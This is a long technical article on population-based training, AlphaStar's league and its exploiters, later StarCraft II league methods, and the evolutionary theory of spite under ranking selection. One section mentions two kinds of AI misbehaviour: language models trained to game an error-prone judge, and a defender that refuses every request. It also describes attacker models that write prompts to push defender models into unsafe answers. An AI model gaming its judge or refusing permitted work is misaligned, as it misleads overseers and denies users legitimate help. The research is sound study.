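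Good starting hyperparameters also can't fully replace population-based training. Xu and colleagues combined a population's final hyperparameters into one fixed configuration and used it to train new models on a different set of tasks. These models beat the original baseline but did worse than models trained with population-based training. Jaderberg and colleagues had found the same with game-playing agents, and concluded that changing the hyperparameters during training was an important part of the benefit.

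### Greed for short-term gains

The exploit step ranks workers by their current performance, which can be a poor guide to how they will finish. For example, a high learning rate makes large changes to the weights, which is useful for much of training but keeps the network from settling. Lowering the rate usually improves the score at once. A worker that lowers it early therefore climbs the ranking and gets copied, even if a worker with a higher rate would have finished ahead.

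Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, compared schedules found by population-based training with a hand-tuned schedule on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks reached 71.7% accuracy with the schedules from population-based training and 76.6% with the hand-tuned one, which kept the learning rate high for longer.

The damage may only appear in long runs. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained 32 agents to control simulated robots, with the bottom quarter copying the top quarter every million steps. Population-based training was ahead of random search on three of the five robots after 50 million steps, but behind on four after a billion. On a two-legged walker, its score rose only from 3,822 to 3,870 between those points, while random search's score rose from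 3,309 to 7,005.

Simulated humanoids can get stuck running on one leg. An agent that begins to change its gait will usually score worse at first, and frequent selection may overwrite it before the new gait raises its score.

Selecting less often gives agents more time to train between comparisons, but it also leaves bad agents running for longer. Doulazmi and colleagues found that comparing agents every 10, 25 or 50 million steps generally produced better long-run results than comparing them every million steps, though the best interval varied from robot to robot.

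### Luck and lost diversity

A worker may happen to find a good strategy that the others have missed. When the exploit step copies its weights to other workers, they gain the strategy too. Jaderberg and colleagues attributed part of the improvement on DeepMind Lab to lucky discoveries spreading through the population in this way.

But a worker may also score well only because its ten episodes were easy. Its copies won't have the same luck, so their scores fall back towards its true skill. If chance contributes as much to the variance of the measured scores as skill does, one round of truncation raises average skill by only 0.40 standard deviations of skill, instead of the 0.56 it would gain if chance had no effect on the scores.

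Doulazmi and colleagues tested copying without tuning by giving all 32 agents the same fixed hyperparameters, so the outer loop could only copy the weights of agents that had done well by chance. This beat training 32 agents independently on two of the robots, but it could do worse on others because repeated copying left too little variety in the population. They concluded that luck accounts for a significant share of the gains from population-based methods.

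The workers' ancestry also shows the loss of variety. In each of two runs, one on image generation and one on Atari, Jaderberg and colleagues found that all the final workers descended from a single starting worker. The exploit step only copies networks already in the population, so the number of surviving lineages can never rise. Several lineages lasted a long time before one took over, which gave the algorithm time to compare different solutions.

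### Later versions

Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT addresses PBT's greediness by splitting the population into groups. One group ranks its workers by their current scores, as before. Another ranks them by how quickly their networks would improve under the first group's hyperparameters, which an extra worker measures by copying the network and training it with those hyperparameters. A worker with a high learning rate and a mediocre score can therefore rank well if its network improves rapidly once the rate is lowered. FIRE PBT reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, almost matching the hand-tuned schedule. The method relies on the assumption that, of two similar networks, the one improving faster will end up better.

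Doulazmi and colleagues considered that assumption too strong and let some agents train for longer between selections. They divided 32 agents into four groups that selected every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. A weak agent in a faster group could copy both weights and hyperparameters from a slower group. Agents in slower groups copied only the weights from faster ones, so that prematurely low learning rates wouldn't spread. The two-legged walker scored 9,545 after a billion steps, well above both random search and ordinary population-based training.

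Several other versions replace the random hyperparameter changes with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict what settings will work next. These versions are still greedy if they optimise for the next ranking. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, showed that the mathematical guarantees for these methods concern the greedy schedule and don't establish that the methods approach the best schedule. They found no version that beat the others both when short-term gains help long-term performance and when they harm it.

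The same three researchers proposed restarts in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025). When progress stalls, their method starts a new round with more training between selections. Half the networks get new random weights, which starts new lineages. The other half keep their earlier weights, shrunk and with some noise added. On average over eight tasks, the method matched or outperformed five earlier versions of population-based training.

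Xu and colleagues dealt with noisy scores by making it harder to overwrite a model. They overwrote a model only if it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best model by at least the larger of one standard deviation of the population's scores and 5% of the best score. If the best model gets 80% of the puzzles right, the margin is at least 4 percentage points. When the gap was smaller, they changed at most the model's hyperparameters. Their validation set had 229 puzzles, with two attempts at each, so chance could easily shift a score by about 2 points. They also compared models after equal running time, because some settings make training much slower.

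Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, ranked networks on pairs of goals such as accuracy and fairness. If one network scores 90 for accuracy and 70 for fairness, and another scores 85 and 80, neither is better on both. A third, with 84 and 75, ranks below the second because it is worse on both. Among networks that don't beat each other on both goals, the method favours those whose results are far from the ones already ranked, which helps preserve a range of trade-offs. With 32 workers, it outperformed random search and versions of population-based training that combined the goals into one score.

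Some mathematical models of the method don't use ranking. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a version that uses Boltzmann selection, set so that a one-point lead makes a network 2.7 times as likely to be copied. Results proved for that rule don't automatically apply to truncation.

### The workers never meet

In all the 2017 experiments, each worker attempted the task separately. The DeepMind Lab agents explored their own copies of each maze, and the translation networks translated the same fixed set of sentences. As with the image classifiers, a worker could overtake another but couldn't make it perform worse, so selection on rank could not reward spite. Selection favored short-term gains because workers were compared too early, which didn't require any rivalry between them.

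In image generation, the contest was between two networks within each worker. One generated images, and the other tried to tell them from real ones. The exploit step copied both networks together, so neither could gain a place in the population at the other's expense.

Some later ranking rules depend more subtly on the other workers. In Dushatskiy and colleagues' method, a network can drop in the ranking because another network produces nearly the same result. FIRE PBT ranks some workers by adding up comparisons of their improvement with the other workers'. Even under these rules, a worker can't slow another's training or damage its network.

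Population-based training doesn't have to keep its workers apart, and in Capture the Flag the agents played each other.

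## AlphaStar's league: main agents and exploiters

AlphaStar's agents also trained by playing each other, but winners did not replace losers. AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units, and sees enemy units only when they come near the player's own. Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents in a league, a growing pool of learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions, and used win rates mainly to decide which agents played each other.

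### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against the latest version of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the learner wins some games and loses others, and can learn from both. Programs trained this way play Go, chess and shogi better than any human.

But an agent can keep beating its latest version without getting any better overall. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that mostly plays rock will learn to play paper, because paper beats its current self. Then it will learn scissors, and then rock again, returning to where it started even though each change was an improvement against the previous version. StarCraft has many loops of this kind because its designers gave each unit strengths and weaknesses against others. If an agent stops making early attacks, it also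 stops practising the defence against them, and may later lose to an attack it used to beat.

Fictitious self-play addresses this by making the agent play all its earlier versions equally often. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, which beats it. The history is now half rock and half paper, and the best reply is still paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors becomes the best reply only when the history contains more than twice as many papers as rocks. As the history grows, its shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each, the one mix that no opponent can beat on average.

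In any two-player zero-sum game, the mix of past versions converges on an equilibrium like this if each new version is a best reply to the mix before it. A neural network is never exactly a best reply, so in practice the guarantee is only approximate. The guarantee also applies only to the history as a whole, so the newest version may keep switching between rock, paper and scissors forever. This is a problem for a trainer who wants one good agent at the end.

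### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Playing every old version equally often also wastes games, because a strong agent beats most of them nearly every time. Vinyals and colleagues introduced prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to how often the learner beats them. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the learner's win rates against the n snapshots in a pool, the chance that its next opponent is snapshot i is

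P(i) = f(xᵢ) / (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ))

The league used two versions of the priority function f. The default, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, gives most games to the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger p concentrates the games further on them. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), is largest at a win rate of 50%, so it favours opponents close to the learner's level.

Suppose the learner beats the pool's three snapshots in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the default weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.90, gives the share of the learner's games played against that snapshot. The alternative gives weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50.

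| Learner's win rate | Fictitious self-play | PFSP, (1 − x)² | PFSP, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% of games | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default matters most when one snapshot has a trick the others lack. Suppose the learner wins 90% of its games against 99 snapshots and 10% against the hundredth. Under fictitious self-play, only 1% of its games are against the snapshot with the trick, so its average stays excellent even if it keeps losing most of them. With p = 2, that snapshot gets 45% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a shift from maximising the average result to something closer to maximising the worst one.

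The default gives the highest possible weight to opponents that the learner never beats, but a weak learner that keeps losing gets little information about which of its actions were better than others. Main exploiters, and main agents that were struggling, therefore used x(1 − x) instead.

### The three types of agent

Every agent in the league started from a network that Vinyals and colleagues had trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. This supervised agent was better than 84% of ranked players. The three types of agent differed only in whom they played, when they added a snapshot to the league and whether they ever reset to the supervised agent's weights.

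| Type | Opponents | Adds a snapshot | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all snapshots, 15% PFSP against forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older snapshots if it is losing badly | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every snapshot |
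| League exploiter | PFSP against all snapshots | On beating every snapshot in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each snapshot |

A main agent is trained to beat every player in the league. It plays 15% of its games against "forgotten" opponents, which are old snapshots of main agents that it can no longer beat, or against strong past exploiters. If there are no opponents of either kind, those games become self-play.

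A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents and can ignore the rest of the league. After a reset it may lose almost every game, so while its win rate is below 20%, it plays half its games against older snapshots of the main agents, chosen with weight x(1 − x). A league exploiter looks for strategies that work against every snapshot in the league. Both kinds can settle on a narrow attack that a well-prepared opponent would easily stop, since no agent trains specifically to exploit them.

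AlphaStar's full league had 12 learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three races. It ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 snapshots. Each learner played 16,000 games at a time and processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that speed, a main exploiter had a little under a day to find a weakness before its weights were reset to their starting values.

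The final main agents played 90 games on Battle.net, the official StarCraft II server, and won 61. Their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study them between games. Vinyals and colleagues noted that the test did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit the agents in repeated play.

### What the exploiters and PFSP added

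Vinyals and colleagues tested which parts of the league mattered by running smaller versions with only Protoss agents, on one map, for 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the full league's speed. They added the exploiters one type at a time.

| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
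| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

By AlphaStar's Elo formula, the gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% of games against the version trained without exploiters. The last column measures how well one league performs against another when both use their least exploitable mix of agents. This measure rose far more than the Elo ratings, though part of the rise may come from the exploiters, since including them gives a league a more varied set of agents.

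The Elo test may also slightly favour main agents that trained with league exploiters. Its opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, and these main agents would have met similar play in training.

In another set of runs, Vinyals and colleagues used only main agents and varied how the agents chose their opponents. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

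| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents that forgot a lot. Fictitious self-play mostly eliminated the forgetting but learned much more slowly. Prioritising the opponents (PFSP) gained 130 Elo points over fictitious self-play, so its advantage in these runs was mainly in strength. It changed the forgetting by only one percentage point, which is too little to draw conclusions from. The mixture did best on both measures, but it beat plain self-play by only 21 Elo points, so the reason to use it is that it forgets less.

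Human data mattered more than any of this. An agent that learned without it reached an Elo of 149, while the supervised agent had an Elo of 936 before any reinforcement learning. The exploiters also depended on human data, because each reset returned them to the supervised agent.

The full league also contained the loops it was meant to deal with. Vinyals and colleagues looked for loops of three agents, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Some difference is to be expected because there were more exploiters than main agents. But if a quarter of the snapshots were main agents, the difference in numbers would explain a ratio of only about 60 to 1, and the actual ratio was about 15,000 to 1. The main agents had come close to a simple order in which newer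 ones beat older ones, while the exploiters continued to beat each other in loops.

### The league selects opponents, not parents

In the version of AlphaStar's league that Vinyals and colleagues published in *Nature*, no agent received a better agent's weights. The main agents never reset, and gradient descent updated their weights after wins and losses throughout training.

Win rates determined how often a learner played each snapshot. They could also trigger an exploiter's next snapshot, which in turn affected when the exploiter reset. None of these uses created a copy of a successful agent that continued to learn.

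The reset rule is close to the reverse of the exploit step in population-based training, which copies the weights of workers that do well into other workers. A main exploiter that beats all three main agents is saved as a frozen snapshot and then reset, losing everything it has learned. One that fails to beat them is also saved and reset, but only after 4 billion steps. A league exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset after a snapshot, whether it succeeded or timed out. Success therefore makes a reset happen sooner, and both kinds of exploiter are reset to the supervised agent, however good the other members of the league are.

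PFSP is far more likely to pick a snapshot that beats the main agents than one that loses to them. This resembles selection, but no learner inherits the snapshot's weights. The snapshot changes the practice that the main agents get, and they have to learn any similar strategy from their own games.

The league selects opponents, not parents. It meets only one of the three conditions for comparing a training method with an evolving population, which is that agents can lower each other's scores. A trait can still become common because all the agents start by imitating human players and are penalized when their choices drift from the supervised agent's, and because the main agents face the same pool of opponents. But the league doesn't copy agents more often for having a trait, so a trait can't spread that way.

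### The January 2019 version

An earlier version of AlphaStar may have been closer to evolution. In December 2018 it beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* describes a league in which new competitors branched from existing ones. The originals stayed as frozen opponents while the copies kept learning.

Each competitor also had its own objective. One might have to beat a particular rival, and another might have to beat a range of competitors while building more of a certain unit. DeepMind adapted these objectives during training, along with the probability of each matchup.

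Branching passes on everything in the parent's weights, as the exploit step does. It amounted to selection on rank only if stronger competitors branched more often, which would have spread their habits by inheritance. The January post doesn't explain how DeepMind chose the parents. It reports that risky early attacks were popular at first and later disappeared, but selection, branching without selection, or learning alone could have produced this.

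The choice of agents for the matches differed too. The league ran for 14 days. The agents that beat TLO came from around day 9, and those that beat MaNa came from near the end. DeepMind drew them from the league's Nash distribution, the mix of competitors that is hardest to exploit. This selection decided only which agents met the professionals and did not affect what the agents learned. In the *Nature* version, the agents that played on Battle.net were the three main agents.

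According to DeepMind, the training was fully automatic by October and started only from supervised agents, whereas the earlier league had used agents from past experiments. DeepMind, quoted by the news site Inverse, said the earlier work had "stitched together agents produced by a variety of methods and algorithms". Claims about how AlphaStar evolved therefore depend on the version, since learners branched from other learners in the one that beat the two professionals but not in the one that reached Grandmaster level.

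### Training partners that play to win

In the October post, DeepMind said the league's key insight was that "playing to win is insufficient". It compared the exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by trying to expose the player's flaws, instead of preparing to beat every opponent.

Exploiters, like main agents, learned from wins and losses. Main agents also received some extra rewards for following openings taken from human games. Neither kind of agent was rewarded when an opponent later improved, so a main exploiter would have received the same reward for each win against a main agent that had stopped learning.

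Exploiters help the main agents because of how DeepMind arranged the league. When an exploiter beats a main agent, gradient descent adjusts the main agent's weights in response to the defeat. The exploiter's snapshot stays in the pool, where PFSP keeps choosing it as an opponent until the main agent can beat it. The reset makes the exploiter start its search over, and it may find a different weakness next time. DeepMind's description is a fair account of what exploiters do for the league, but not of what they are trained to do.

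It is also hard to tell whether the main exploiters were still finding the main agents' flaws by the end of training. Their results got worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. There was some independent support for this, because the main agents also improved against 17 strategies that were not part of the league. But an exploiter will also lose more often if it has become too weak to find the flaws that remain. Two later projects, both at Tencent, concluded that this was at least part of the explanation.

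### Copying returns in TStarBot-X

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to train a Zerg agent in the same way at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's training speed. Their reimplementation failed, and in several attempts the main agent settled within a few days on one of two simple early attacks.

They blamed much of the trouble on the resets. On their hardware, giving exploiters as many steps between resets as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days each time. With fewer steps, an exploiter that restarted from the supervised agent could hardly catch up with a main agent that had never stopped learning. Their supervised agent was also weaker than DeepMind's, so the exploiters had more to learn after each reset.

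Han and colleagues responded with exploiters that build on earlier exploiters. In one design, the evolutionary exploiter, each new learner inherits the weights of the past exploiter of its kind with the best win rate against the main agent. This brings back selection on rank, but only among exploiters. In trials, when snapshots were taken too close together, the league quickly filled with strong exploiters that used similar strategies, which disrupted the main agent's training.

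The formal run used a gentler rule, the adaptive evolutionary exploiter. A new learner can inherit only from an exploiter that is the newest in its line and wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several qualify, the learner inherits from the one closest to 50%. If none qualifies, it starts from its original supervised model.

In an example from Han and colleagues, the second exploiter, trained in the second period, has a win rate above 50% against the main agent, which rules it out as a parent. No other exploiter qualifies, so the third learner starts afresh. By the next period the main agent has improved, and the second exploiter's win rate has fallen to 48%, while the third's is 40%. The fourth learner therefore inherits from the second.

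The rule chooses parents by their results but doesn't favour the best. It compares exploiters by their records against the main agent, so an exploiter can't improve its chances by beating another exploiter. The main agent, which is the one people want to use, never inherits from another agent.

After 57 days the league had produced 583 agents, and the main agents had won 35 of 36 games against four human players ranked Master or Grandmaster. It is hard to tell how much inheritance contributed, because Han and colleagues had also added hand-written rules for some situations and a method that kept each new version close to the previous one. They tested the new exploiters separately in a week-long run, in which the main agent became stronger but the league as a whole improved only slightly. They attributed the small improvement to the exploiters catching up with the main agent so easily early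 in training that they no longer qualified as parents. The next learners then had to start afresh, much as AlphaStar's exploiters did, so this run hardly tested inheritance either.

### Exploiters with a goal

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues gave each exploiter a particular strategy to work on. They suspected that exploiters fail late in training because they have too little time to search the whole game. The strategies came from human games, and each consisted of an opening sequence of buildings and units and a summary of what the player went on to build.

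Some exploiters worked on the strategies that the main agent won with most often. At every reset they took the main agent's latest weights, then kept to a single strategy until the next reset and looked for small ways to execute it better. Others worked on strategies that the main agent executed badly. These exploiters reset to the supervised agent and earned a reward for each correct building or unit until their first mistake.

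When weights pass from one learner to another here, the main agent is always the source because that is its assigned role. Ranking doesn't affect this, so the main agent would still be the source if an exploiter were beating it. The ranking applies to the strategies, which work more like instructions than like members of a population.

Huang and colleagues compared their agent with their own reimplementation of AlphaStar after ten days of training on the same hardware. They tested each main agent against every snapshot from the two leagues. Against their hardest opponents, the new agent won 44% of games and the reimplemented AlphaStar won 1%. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84% and 70%, so most of the benefit came from removing glaring weaknesses.

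The new exploiters account for only part of the improvement. Huang and colleagues had also trained their agents to predict what the opponent was building and to send out scouts. In five-day runs, the reimplemented AlphaStar won 6% of games against the opponent that beat it most often. The new exploiters alone raised this to 21%, prediction and scouting alone raised it to 19%, and both together raised it to 50%.

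They also found evidence of such weaknesses in the original AlphaStar. In the games DeepMind released from Battle.net, Grandmaster players beat it easily with some uncommon strategies, including an early attack called a cannon rush. This fits their view that the exploiters had stopped finding the remaining flaws. It is also consistent with the gains Vinyals and colleagues measured, since an agent can improve against 17 known strategies and still lose to another.

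Huang and colleagues had three professionals play their agent 20 times each, to test it against people who could learn its habits. The agent won 32 of the 60 games. It was ahead of all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they became familiar with it. AlphaStar's final agents played 30 anonymous games per race, which would be unlikely to reveal such a decline.

### Attackers and defenders in language models

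Developers have used a similar arrangement to make language models safer. An attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model give answers that it shouldn't, a judge decides whether each attempt worked, and the models learn from the verdicts. The attacker roughly corresponds to a main exploiter and the defender to a main agent. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) classifies this kind of adversarial training as asymmetric co-evolution, in which models improve by playing different roles against or alongside each other.

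An attacker and a defender can train against each other without selection on rank. With only one of each, there is nothing to rank, and each can learn by gradient descent from its own wins and losses. A developer could keep many attackers and replace the worst with copies of the best, which would be selection on rank among the attackers. Even then, the defender wouldn't compete with them for a place in the population.

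Some of the league's problems are likely to carry over. A defender that only meets the latest attacker may forget how to handle an earlier one, and the obvious remedy is to keep old attackers or old prompts in training. But Yu and colleagues point out that examples suited to an early, weaker model become too easy as the model improves and then waste its training. Vinyals and colleagues gave the same reason for replacing fictitious self-play with PFSP. Yu and colleagues also warn that a model which invents tasks tends to drift towards familiar ones. Han and colleagues saw something similar when their StarCraft agents settled on two simple attacks.

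Deciding who won is harder with language models than in StarCraft. The game records a loss when all of a player's buildings are gone, but a judge of written answers can be wrong. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge about which answer was better. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria and from 64% to 84% with them. These weren't safety examples, and a judge built to spot harmful answers may do better. But if the judge can be misled, gradient descent will reinforce whatever an attacker or a defender does to mislead it.

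Unlike a StarCraft player, the defender could beat every attacker by refusing to answer anything, so developers have to reward it for being useful as well as for staying safe.

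## Why small populations can favour harming rivals

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether natural selection could favour spite, in which an animal harms itself to harm another more. A few years earlier he had thought it couldn't, but according to *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001), he changed his mind after discussions with George Price, who also worked on the mathematics of selection. A gene becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring than the rest of the population, which they can do by having more offspring themselves or by making the others have fewer.

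### How much harm is enough

Suppose a population has N members, and one of them can give up c points to take h points from another member, picked at random. The actor's score falls by c. The other N − 1 members lose h between them, so their average falls by h/(N − 1). The actor therefore gains on its average rival if

h/(N − 1) > c

In a population of two, one rival bears all the harm, so selection favours the harmful act whenever the rival loses more than the actor does. In a population of 30, the rival must lose more than 29 times as much as the actor, and in a population of 1,000, more than 999 times as much. In an infinitely large population, no amount of harm to one rival would be enough.

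The agent in the berry field gave up one berry to trample three. That puts it ahead of a single rival, and ahead of the average of two rivals, whose mean loss is 1.5 berries. With three rivals it breaks even, and with more it falls behind.

Here h is the total harm, so selection can favour an act that hurts everybody, whatever the population size. If muddying a shared well lowers the actor's score by one point and every other member's by two, the actor gains on the average rival whether the population has two members or two thousand. But few acts can harm every member of a large population at so little loss to the actor.

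### Negative relatedness

Hamilton reached the threshold by way of his theory of why animals help their relatives. Hamilton's rule says that a gene for a social act spreads if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling pays if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. When the act does harm, b is negative, and the left side can be positive only if r is negative too.

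Negative relatedness sounds impossible if relatedness means sharing ancestors, but r compares the recipient with the population as a whole. Foster and colleagues give the formula

r = (p_R − p) / (p_A − p)

where p is the gene's frequency in the population, p_A its frequency among actors and p_R its frequency among recipients. Suppose one member out of ten carries the gene. Then p is 0.1, p_A is 1, and p_R is 0 because the only carrier can't be its own victim. That makes r equal to −0.1/0.9, or −1/9. If three of the ten carry the gene, each carrier has nine possible victims, two of them carriers. Now p_R is 2/9 and p is 0.3, and r again comes to −1/9.

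The relatedness r between an actor and a random other member of a population of N is −1/(N − 1). It is negative because the actor counts towards the population's average but is not one of its own possible victims. Substituting r and b = −h into Hamilton's rule, rb > c, again gives h/(N − 1) > c. The value of r is −1 in a population of two and about −0.03 in a population of 30, and it approaches zero as the population grows.

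### Spite or selfishness

Biologists disagree about whether such acts are spiteful. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) derived the same relatedness but argued that earlier researchers had misread it. They defined an individual's fitness as the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. An animal that harms its rivals may gain by that measure, because its own young then face less competition.

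Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter illustrate the distinction with an example in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*. Four adults each produce two young, but there is room for only four survivors, so each adult can expect one. One adult then gives up one of its young to destroy both of another's. Five young remain for the four places, so each has an 80% chance of surviving. The actor can now expect 0.8 survivors instead of one, while the two bystanders can expect 1.6 each. A gene for this behaviour could spread only if the bystanders were likely enough to carry it too.

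If the actor loses only half an offspring on average from the same act, 5.5 young compete for the four places. The actor produces fewer young but can expect about 1.09 survivors, more than it could without the act. Patel and colleagues would call this selfish, because the actor gains more from reduced competition than it loses. Their mathematics implies that true spite, where the actor ends up with fewer surviving offspring, can evolve only if the actor directs the harm at individuals less related to it than the ones who benefit.

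Patel and colleagues applied this to an old puzzle about territories. In 1977 the ecologist Jared Verner suggested that some animals hold more land than they need, just to keep others off it. Knowlton and Parker (1979) modelled the idea in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*. Patel and colleagues re-analysed a version of the model in which the best territory size is 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a is the loss of fertility for each extra unit of land. If a is 0.05, the best size is 2 units in a population of ten and 0.2 units in a population of a hundred. They got the same answer as the original model but classified the behaviour as selfish.

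The disagreement is over whether to call this spite, since both ways of measuring the actor's loss predict the same behaviour. Game theorists generally measure that loss in payoffs instead of surviving offspring, and by that measure the owner of an oversized territory is spiteful.

### Schaffer's finite populations

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant can't beat once everyone has adopted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who developed the concept, defined it for an infinite population, in which one mutant has no noticeable effect on anyone else's average payoff. Schaffer (1988) extended the definition to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* and found that the stable strategies are spiteful, more so as the population shrinks.

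In a game for two players, the reason is visible in the averages. Write π(A, B) for the payoff of a player using strategy A against one using B. One mutant playing M joins N − 1 residents playing R, and everyone plays everyone else. The mutant averages π(M, R). Each resident meets N − 2 other residents and the mutant, so it averages

[(N − 2) × π(R, R) + π(R, M)] / (N − 1)

The residents' strategy is stable if the mutant's average is no higher than theirs. When N is very large, π(R, M) has almost no effect on the residents' average, and the condition becomes the usual one that no player can do better by switching. When N is 2, the condition is that π(M, R) is no greater than π(R, M), so stability depends only on whether the mutant outscores its single opponent, not on how much either scores.

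The earlier Hawk–Dove game with ten agents, where hawks and doves tie at six hawks, shows how this lowers the players' scores. At the tie, each agent gets 6 points from its nine games. If one hawk became a dove, it would get 8 points, but the remaining hawks would get 12 because each would meet one fewer hawk and one more dove. The agent would score more than before but fall behind the hawks. By staying a hawk, it gives up 2 points and lowers the others' scores by more than 4 each on average. In a population of 100, the tie is at 51 hawks, just above the half that the infinite-population model predicts.

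### What ranking adds

So far, an agent has had to gain on its average rival. When a program replaces the lowest-ranked members, an agent may need to overtake only one rival to avoid being replaced.

Suppose the lowest three scores among ten agents are 9, 10 and 11, and the program replaces the bottom two agents. The agent on 10 would be replaced. If it gives up half a point to lower the score of the agent on 11 by 3 points, the lowest three scores become 8, 9 and 9.5. The program then replaces the other two agents, and the agent that started on 10 survives.

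This act fails the earlier test because the average rival loses 3/9 of a point, less than the half point the agent loses. Under proportionate selection, it would have cut the agent's share of the total from 10 out of 200 (5.0%) to 9.5 out of 196.5 (4.8%).

The agent's calculation doesn't depend on the size of the population. The agent trails its rival by one point, so it has to make the rival lose at least one point more than it loses itself, while staying above the agent with 9 points. It could do the same in a population of ten thousand if it could find the agent just above the cut.

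Finding that agent is essential, because ranking gives no special reward for small harms to random rivals. Suppose all the agents have equal prospects, with enough luck in their scores that a slightly lower score only slightly reduces the chance of surviving. Adding a point to everyone's score doesn't change the ranking, so an agent's gain from one extra point must equal its total loss when every rival gains a point. By symmetry, each rival accounts for 1/(N − 1) of that loss, so harming a random rival pays only if h/(N − 1) > c, as before. Proportionate selection has the same threshold when all the scores are equal, but ranking makes a difference when an agent near the cut-off can choose its victim.

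### Survival decided one contest at a time

Selection can favour harming rivals even in a large population if each contest decides who replaces whom. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models an infinite population in which members meet in random pairs. After each game, the member with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy, with probability proportional to the gap between their payoffs. Only the two players' payoffs affect the switch, so each contest works like a population of two.

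They also studied mixtures of this rule and the usual one, which compares the average payoffs of the two strategies. They simulated 1,000 members playing a Hawk–Dove game with food worth 0.4 and a fighting penalty of 0.6, and varied the weight given to the single contest.

| Weight on the single contest | Hawks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 667 |
| 10% | 815 |
| 20% | 1,000 |
| 40% | 1,000 |

A hawk always outscores a dove it meets, and two hawks score the same, so selection on a single contest can only replace doves with hawks. The average payoff is about 0.07 with 667 hawks and −0.1 with 1,000, and everyone would have been better off in the original mix.

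Comparing members in pairs doesn't by itself favour harming rivals. If each member's score is an average over many opponents, attacking one opponent barely helps the attacker when it is compared with a different member.

When members choose whom to meet, the outcome can also depend on whether success is measured by average or total payoff. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) simulated 50 agents that learned from experience whom to visit and sometimes copied one another's behaviour. Spiteful agents gave up some of their own payoff to hurt whomever they met. All agents learned to visit the peaceful ones, so spiteful agents had few encounters, but most of these were with peaceful agents and went well for the spiteful ones. Spite took over the population when agents copied whoever had the highest average payoff per encounter, provided the harm was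 large enough compared with the payoff given up to inflict it. In a simplified version of the model, the harm had to be more than three times that loss. Spite always died out when agents copied whoever had the highest total payoff.

### Copying the most profitable firm

Economists found the same effect in markets. Two firms make the same product at no cost. The price is 12 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and after each round the firm with the lower profit copies the other's output. They start at 4 units each, where neither can raise its profit by changing its output alone. Then one firm tries larger outputs.

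| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 and 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

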